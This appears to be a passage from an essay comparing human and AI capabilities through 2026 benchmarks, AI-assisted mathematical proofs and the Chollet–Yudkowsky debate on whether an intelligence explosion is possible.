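People contributed to these results to different degrees. Alpöge guided the approach to the Riemann hypothesis, but "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", he says in a quotation in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). A month earlier, Anthropic had refuted a central assumption in computer science about how long it takes to solve a logic problem called 3-SAT. Its paper, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), credits an internal Claude model with finding the core algorithm without human input.

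The comparison of models to libraries and markets no longer covers what models can do, because a library could not have proved the Riemann hypothesis. This doesn't make the models independent of culture. They learned from human writing and worked on problems that people had posed. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis was written in Lean, a language that people built so that a computer could check every step of an argument. It relied on definitions that mathematicians had worked out over generations, and Lean's community certified it the next day.

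A human mathematician who proved the hypothesis would have depended on culture in nearly all the same ways, and nobody would say that this person had merely organised other people's work. The fourth premise, that other people did most of the thinking a person relies on, seems to be true of Claude as well, but it doesn't prevent a person or Claude from discovering something new.

No one yet knows whether a machine could have got this far in mathematics without human writing. Lean can check a proof as mechanically as the rules of Go determine a winner, so a program could in principle start with the rules of logic and prove theorems from there. But the rules of logic don't determine which theorems are worth proving. Go has a fixed aim, while mathematicians keep inventing new objects and questions, and a program without human mathematics might fill its memory with valid proofs of uninteresting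 theorems. Still, AlphaGo Zero learned Go without human games, which is a reason not to call this impossible.

Culture probably matters more to machines where they have neither an automatic way to check their answers nor an easy way to practice. To learn how a hospital should break bad news, or what a court will accept as evidence, a model needs information about what people have done and how others responded, which no amount of computing could derive from rules.

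### Knowledge that outlasts understanding

When machines find and keep knowledge, people may have it without understanding it. In *Immortal AI, Mortal Life* (2026), the biologist Hyunjin Shim observes that AI can store knowledge persistently, while human understanding in a sense resets with every generation and education has to rebuild it. A proof can now enter human culture as a good bow once did, used by people who don't know why it works.

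The first version of the proof of the Riemann hypothesis was 17 million lines of Lean. Someone who spent five seconds on each line, for 1,800 hours a year, would take about 13 years to read it. Michael Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) confirmed a second version, posted five days after the first, with only 76,000 lines. Reading that version at the same speed would take about 106 hours. Understanding either version would take much longer, but the shorter one at least fits into a working life. Machines that produce new knowledge may also be able to make it easier to learn.

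Shim is more worried that people will come to think alike, and warns of monocultures of knowledge if researchers all rely on the same AI. Most antibiotics, for example, are small molecules, to which bacteria quickly develop resistance. Yet most research uses AI and other methods to find more such molecules, while riskier new strategies get less attention. Shim blames this only partly on excitement about AI and does not measure how much it contributed. The general worry is reasonable, since the AI-assisted stories in Doshi and Hauser's experiment were also less diverse. But Shim also argues that generative AI may stifle creativity because it works by averaging and predicting patterns, which is hard to reconcile with the mathematics of 2026.

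Shim's advice to teachers has the same difficulty. Shim thinks they should spend less time on content that AI has already mastered and more on capacities such as thinking outside the box, identifying core problems and dealing with other people. Thinking outside the box no longer looks safely unique to humans. Identifying core problems is a better candidate for now, but judging whether a problem matters, or whether a statement in Lean means what mathematicians intended, requires knowing a good deal of the content that Shim wants taught less.

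## What should be compared with what: person, society and machine

Claude helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had failed to prove for 167 years. On this problem, the model did better than any one mathematician. It is harder to say that it did better than mathematicians as a group, because it had learned from their work and one of them was guiding it. Under the seventh premise, anyone who compares human and machine minds must allow for the fact that people learn slowly, have short careers and cannot be copied. In practice, this mostly means choosing and stating a unit of comparison.

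| Human side | Machine side | What the comparison can tell |
|---|---|---|
| One person without books or tools | One copy of a model without tools | How much each has already learned |
| One person with the usual tools | One agent with the usual tools | Which could take on a particular job |
| A team | Many copies working together | Which gets more done in a given time |
| A society and its records | AI systems and all they draw on | Very little, since both include the same records |

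People often compare across rows. Business Today's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* reports that 1,000 copies of Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's leading public model, took 30 hours to put an existing proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form that a computer can check. If every copy worked the whole time, the total was 30,000 hours, or nearly 17 years of one person's working hours. A mathematician who hears "30 hours" and feels slow is comparing one person with 1,000 copies, a workforce the size of a large firm.

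### An exam that nobody could pass alone

Nearly 1,000 specialists contributed to *Humanity's Last Exam*, a test of 2,500 questions at the frontier of many subjects. In early 2025 the best model got 8% right. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) gives Fable 5.2's current score as 74.2% with tools.

As an invented example, suppose the exam covers 100 specialities equally, and each specialist can answer 90% of the questions in their own speciality and 2% of the rest. One specialist working alone would score just under 3%. A panel of 100 specialists, one from each speciality, would score 90% if they passed every question to the right colleague. Fable's score of 74.2% is about 26 times the first figure and well below the second, so whether the model is far ahead of people or still behind them depends on which comparison is used.

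Tools make a fairly small difference to the result. Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier model, scored 56.8% without tools and 64.7% when it could search the web and run code. (The testers blocked websites known to discuss the exam, and a second model checked the transcripts for copied answers.) Most of what the model needed was therefore already in its weights. But even the lower score measures equipped ability in the sense used here, since the model learned nearly all of what it knew from human writing.

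Every question also has an answer that somebody already knew. A perfect score would show that a model had matched the knowledge of many specialists, but not that it could discover anything new.

### One freelancer or 358

In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) introduced a test that looks more like a contest between one agent and one person. An AI agent attempts a job that a professional freelancer has already done, such as redesigning an engagement ring for a different stone or animating a one-minute advertisement. Judges decide whether a reasonable client would find the agent's work at least as good as the professional's. According to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the 240 jobs came from 358 freelancers in 23 fields, and half of the jobs took the professional more than 11.5 hours.

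The best agent succeeded at 2.5% of the jobs when the test came out in October 2025. The best score had risen to 15.8% by July 2026, and in November Anthropic reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2. The setup used in the July tests was already closer to a small team than to one model. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, each agent had a computer with over 30 professional programs and up to 24 hours for a job, and a second agent acted as a demanding client, sending the work back until it was satisfied.

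The test also compares the agent with a whole group of people. Each job sets it against one professional, but no professional could do all the jobs. Someone who could match the original work half the time in one of the 23 fields, and never in the others, would score about 2%. The freelancers as a group score 100% by definition, because their own work is the standard. They also supplied the jobs, so each is judged on work they had already done successfully. If a second professional in the right field would match the first only half the time, sending every job to such a person would give a score of 50%, not far above Fable's.

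The index is best at measuring how many jobs of this kind a client could now hand to an agent. It leaves out work that involves dealing with clients or takes months to evaluate, so it doesn't measure how many freelancers an agent could replace.

A regular employee is a harder standard to meet. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on real tasks from the research institute Epoch AI, and none met the institute's standard for employees. Part of the reason may be that employees have learned what their colleagues care about and how they like things done. A talented person hired for an afternoon wouldn't know these things either, and might also fail.

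### The best of about three researchers

In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) compared models with individual experts at designing experiments. They kept their eight AI research tasks secret but published a similar one as an example. In the example, the researcher must pick 500 million tokens from about 5 billion in messy web text in nine languages, so that a small model trained on the selection predicts good text as well as possible.

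The person or model being tested only proposed experiments and interpreted the results. The same AI programmer, Claude Opus 4.8, carried out the experiments for everyone. Each attempt could use one chip for up to 40 hours. The main measure was:

compute multiplier = chip hours the expert needed / chip hours the model needed to reach the same score

Claude Opus 5.5 did best, with a multiplier of 2.3, so it needed less than half as much experimental computing as the experts. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37, because there were only eight tasks and the results varied greatly between them.

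"The experts" here means the best attempt at each task. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 people with relevant research experience, about three per task. The best of three is a tougher standard than a typical expert but a much easier one than the best expert in the world. Suppose experts' efficiency follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, with each standard deviation doubling it. The best of three will then on average be about 1.8 times as efficient as a typical expert, and the best of a hundred about 5.7 times. Opus 5.5 would be about 4 times as efficient as a typical expert, 2.3 times as efficient as the best of three, and 0.7 times as efficient as the best of a hundred. This spread is invented, but with any realistic spread the result would depend on how many experts one recruits.

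Comparing experts and the model by cost gives a different result again. An attempt by an expert cost $9,123 on average, including pay, and one by Opus 5.5 cost $282. For the price of one expert attempt, a company could run the model 32 times and keep the best result.

Everyone working on the tasks could also check their progress against a reliable score, which real research often lacks. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the score on four tasks, the multiplier of Claude Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With so few tasks, this drop could be due to chance, and the experts might also have done worse without the score, since they never attempted that version. The tasks did not require anyone to decide which problems were worth studying.

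*TASTE*, a different test with a similar name, tests how well models judge which of two proposals for AI safety research is better. Anthropic estimates that researchers agree with the test's answers 77% of the time, while the best model tested, Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time. But the models judged alone, while the people whose ratings set the answers could discuss and revise them. Before those discussions, human agreement was hardly better than chance. TASTE therefore compares a single model with the settled opinion of a small group, and it also shows how much the group gained by talking.

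### Making a comparison fair

The psychologist Chaz Firestone proposed a general approach to such problems in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (2020), based on the distinction between what a mind can do (competence) and what it does under particular conditions (performance). A machine may fail a test because it lacks an ability, or because something about the test keeps the ability from showing, just as a child who knows an answer may be too shy to give it.

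Some image-recognition programs, for example, label patterns of coloured noise as everyday objects with high confidence. They have to choose from a fixed list of labels and can't answer that a picture looks like nothing. In an earlier experiment by Firestone and Zhenglong Zhou, people who were asked to guess which label a machine had chosen for such pictures did better than chance. People and machines had seemed to see quite different things partly because only the machines had to choose a label.

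Firestone suggests comparing people with machines by giving machines human limits, giving people machine limits, or giving each a version of the task that suits it. TasteVal comes close to this by giving people and models the same programmer and the same chip, but TASTE does not, because only the people could confer.

Whether a comparison should give people and models equal conditions depends on its purpose. A psychologist who wants to know whether a model can judge research as well as a person should let both confer or neither. A company deciding whom to ask needs to know how each will perform in the conditions it can provide, and it can run a thousand copies of a model but can't copy a person. A test that removed every advantage of copying would compare one mind with another fairly, but it wouldn't help much in predicting what machines will do in the world.

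### A different kind of mind, or more experience

Griffiths expects some differences between people and machines to remain however fair the test is. If limits on time, computation and communication have shaped human intelligence, a mind without those limits will have a different kind of intelligence, even if it is just as capable. Go experts have found some moves by AI programs alien. A human player usually makes a move for an intermediate purpose, whereas a program may make one only because it slightly improves the chance of winning many moves later. Griffiths expects machines to become more like people where they face the same limits, such as when software must learn a new user's preferences from a few examples.

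*Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* likewise rejects the idea that all minds can be ranked on one scale. It argues that a silly mistake doesn't prove a system lacks general intelligence, and a brilliant IQ test result doesn't prove it has broad abilities. The Remote Labor Index partly supports this view. In the July tests, jobs that took people longer were no harder for the agents. The agents could finish in minutes some programming jobs that would take a person hours, but they could not transcribe music, which a skilled professional can do quickly.

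TasteVal is a rough check on what happens when people and models face the same limit. Most of the experts' final entries (72%) combined existing methods without changing them much, and so did most entries from the better model runs. No entry contained a wholly new component. Their methods differed, though. The strongest experts began by measuring how much results varied by chance, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check for luck. It also tended to pack several training runs into one experiment, while people usually changed one thing at a time. People and models under the same limit thus got similar results in different ways, which is partly what Griffiths would predict. Some of the similarity may arise because the models learned from human writing.

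The writer Venkatesh Rao suggests that AI is more like a mind that has lived through much more history than like a cleverer one. A machine can learn directly from the records of a great many lives, whereas people can't pool their raw experience, so a reader gets only the writer's conclusions. Rao's example is Magnus Carlsen, who grew up training with chess programs and became world chess champion in 2013. Rao jokes that Carlsen is "really" 200 years old because the programs had absorbed so many games, though he admits that the number is made up.

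Griffiths's calculation about GPT-3 can be repeated for a newer model, which may learn from 10 trillion words. At 150 words a minute, someone would need about 127,000 years to say that many. But that many years of human life would contain fewer years of distinct experience, because human lives repeat one another. Rao guesses that the million years lived by a stable town of 10,000 people over a century might contain only about 230 years of distinct experience.

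Rao's idea separates two things that a test score combines:

skill = amount of experience × skill gained from each unit of experience

People do well on the second factor, as children's rapid word learning shows, while models have an enormous advantage on the first. This explains how a model can know more than any person and still learn slowly. It is less convincing as an account of everything AI does. In TasteVal, Opus 5.5 needed fewer experiments than the experts to reach their scores, so it learned more from each new result. Its earlier training helped, but the experts also benefited from their education.

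### Chollet's case against an intelligence explosion

The choice of unit matters most in the dispute over how fast AI could improve itself. The statistician I. J. Good suggested that a sufficiently advanced machine could design a smarter machine, which could design a still smarter one, until machines far exceeded human intelligence. This is called an intelligence explosion. François Chollet, who created the AI programming library Keras, argued in a 2017 essay that it is impossible. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), quoted the essay at length and answered it the same year in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). Chollet's argument runs roughly as follows:

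1. Every intelligence is specialised for particular problems, so none is truly general.
2. A mind needs a suitable body, environment and upbringing, so a better brain alone achieves little.
3. Exceptionally intelligent people do not gain exceptional power, so their surroundings must limit them more than their brains do.
4. Most human intelligence is in civilisation, in its books, tools and institutions. Civilisation will build advanced AI, and no single AI will be able to build a better one, just as no single person can.
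5. Civilisation has been improving itself for a long time, and bottlenecks have kept its progress roughly linear.

To support the claim about specialisation, Chollet cited the "no free lunch" theorem, by which no method of solving problems beats chance when averaged over all possible problems. Yudkowsky replied that most possible problems have no pattern at all, whereas the real world is full of patterns. His example is a coin that may be biased. Someone who knows nothing about it and has seen *M* heads and *N* tails can estimate the chance of another head by a rule due to Laplace:

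chance of heads = (*M* + 1) / (*M* + *N* + 2)

For a coin that lands heads 73% of the time, a specialist who always predicts 73% can't be beaten. But after 146 heads and 54 tails, Laplace's rule gives 147/202, or 72.8%, which is nearly as good. The rule also works for coins with other biases, where the specialist would do badly. A person is more general still, and would notice if heads and tails alternated, which the rule can't do. So one method can be much more general than another without being good at every problem. This reply is convincing, and the first premise doesn't help Chollet much.

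His argument about upbringing is stronger. A child who grows up without human company does not develop normal human abilities, and the explorers who starved among well-fed people also lacked the right upbringing for where they were. But a machine trained on most of what people have written has received much of this upbringing in months. The premise still applies to things that people seldom write down, such as how to control a body or handle a particular patient. Yudkowsky adds that needing some experience is different from needing a lot of time. Having to spend three days learning to control an octopus's body would hardly hold an AI back.

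The claim about exceptional people depends on treating the machine as one more individual. Boaz Barak (2017), in *on the impossiblity of intelligence explosion*, agrees with Chollet that the people who changed history rarely did so by intelligence alone. But Barak also thinks that a simulated population of average people would speed up science if it were large and fast enough. Even if one genius can't do much alone, a company that can copy a genius has something no society has ever had. Yudkowsky's main objection is that humans are all very alike, so we can learn little from their differences about what a different kind of mind could do. He points out that even the cleverest chimpanzees don't build rockets, yet people have walked on the Moon.

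### Better brains or better culture

People disagree about why humans became so much more powerful than chimpanzees. If better brains were the reason, a fairly small change in biology produced an enormous change in power, and a fairly small improvement in an AI's design might do the same. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky treats the central issue as how much a mind gains by using its intelligence to improve itself. In his reply to Chollet, he argues that human ancestors' brains would not have kept growing for millions of years unless extra brain had been increasingly worth having.

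In *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013), the economist Robin Hanson argues against Yudkowsky that humans got ahead mainly because they were the first animals to share innovations well. On this view, powerful AI will come from a great many improvements across many firms, with no single system suddenly leaving the rest behind. Henrich's idea of the collective brain would similarly suggest that what AI can do depends on how many systems there are and how well they learn from one another and from people.

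A small model shows why both answers can be partly right. Suppose each generation passes on a share *r* of what it knows and discovers *d* new things. Knowledge then levels off at:

ceiling = *d* / (1 − *r*)

With one discovery per generation, a species that passes on 90% of its knowledge levels off at 10 items, and one that passes on 99% levels off at 100. The second species is a tenth better at learning from its elders, perhaps because of a slight difference in its brains, but after many generations it has ten times as much knowledge.

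Culture may in turn have made bigger brains more useful, as the cultural brain hypothesis proposes. Carl Shulman, who researches the future of AI, has made a similar point when discussing what human evolution implies for machines. The long growth of the human brain is therefore weaker evidence for Yudkowsky's view than it seems, since larger brains may have helped partly because there was more to learn.

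The model also suggests that AI can't simply repeat the human leap. Early humans had so much to gain because almost no knowledge had accumulated before them. A language model starts with what humans have accumulated since, so learning slightly better from the same books won't multiply its knowledge tenfold. It does have an advantage at the next stage, because copying brings *r* close to 1, at least while its design stays the same. With *r* at 1, knowledge has no ceiling and grows as fast as machines can make discoveries, and a generation of machines takes months.

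In his 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds*, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano gave another reason to expect a smaller jump. Evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for skill with technology, so it is unsurprising that a few changes made humans far better at it. But AI companies work hard at every stage to make their systems useful, so they are less likely to overlook an easy change that would transform what the systems can do.

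Late 2026 looks more like Hanson's picture, with models from two rival companies, Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, at the top of Epoch AI's index of general capabilities. But this doesn't rule out a later jump, because the companies' systems have only recently begun to do much of the research on their successors.

### Who does the inventing

Much of the fourth premise is true. No one person could have built a modern AI system, and Claude depends on human culture as much as any mathematician does. *The intelligence explosion revisited*, a 2018 paper, makes a related distinction between an individual's intelligence and "techne", the wider ability to solve problems using tools and other aids. But Chollet's conclusion follows only if "a single AI" is like a single person. A model that has learned from most of written culture and runs as thousands of copies is more like a population with its own library.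 Yudkowsky says it matters little to him whether a system consists of a hundred agents or one, if it behaves like one from outside. Much of the disagreement arises because Chollet compares AI to a person, while Yudkowsky compares it to a society.

Yudkowsky shows how badly people combine their efforts with a chess game that Garry Kasparov, then the world's best player, won against thousands of people who chose their moves together online, led by four chess masters. The game is good evidence that a group achieves less than its members' combined abilities would suggest. But it does little to show that a mind can do without culture, because Kasparov had studied chess since childhood and knew what generations of players had worked out.

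The fourth premise is right only in that machines still depend on factories, power stations, laboratories and the people who run them. This dependence would stop a single program from improving itself in isolation, but it would not stop a company's AI systems from improving one another, because the company has all these things.

### What would still slow machines down

The fifth premise matters most for the speed of progress. Yudkowsky considers it obviously wrong about history as a whole, because the world economy has grown exponentially. He broadly accepts that recent science has advanced at a steady pace, but blames this on bureaucracy.

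Chollet gives a different reason: as knowledge grows, scientists need more training and their fields become narrower. Jones found this burden of knowledge among inventors. Machines would avoid much of it because they can copy knowledge, while people, as Yudkowsky points out, have to start from scratch with every birth "instead of copying and pasting the knowledge". A large part of what has slowed human science would therefore not slow machines, which is a good reason not to project its past pace onto them.

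Other bottlenecks remain, because research involves waiting as well as thinking. If thinking takes up a share *p* of the time a project needs, and machines do the thinking *s* times as fast, the whole project speeds up by:

1 / [(1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*]

Yudkowsky guesses that AI researchers who thought 1,000 times as fast would make progress about 50 times as fast. By this formula, his guess implies that thinking takes up about 98% of their time. If thinking takes up 80%, they would progress at most 5 times as fast, and if it takes up half, at most twice as fast, however fast they think.

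But better thinking can also reduce the number of experiments needed. If experiments take up 20% of the time and a machine needs 2.3 times fewer, as Opus 5.5 did in TasteVal, the speedup rises from 5 to about 11. Jaffe and Sherburn found that the leading models' multiplier had doubled every three months since December 2025, but the quality of the final results doubled only about every 15 months.

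They put their estimate into an existing forecast, the AI Futures Model, to see what would happen if the trend continued and applied to AI companies' own research. Better research judgement alone was enough to keep progress accelerating in 88% of simulations, up from 51%, and the median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation, and it assumes that machines will get better at choosing problems as quickly as they have at designing experiments, which TasteVal did not measure.

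A second calculation, using an economic model by Tom Cunningham and colleagues, shows how much depends on the people still involved. In the model, γ measures how much research gains from better researchers. If AI does all the research, progress in AI methods can sustain itself whenever γ is above about 0.21, which is true for most of the estimated range of 0.15 to 0.3. If a third of the research budget still goes to human researchers, progress can sustain itself only in the upper half of that range. If experiments also take more than about 30% of the budget, it can't sustain itself anywhere in the range.

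Chollet's bottlenecks could therefore prevent an explosion for as long as AI research needs substantial human work, but they don't make one impossible. They are likely to matter for longer in medicine than in mathematics. A computer can check a proof within hours, but a trial that measures five-year survival takes five years, however many copies of a model are running.
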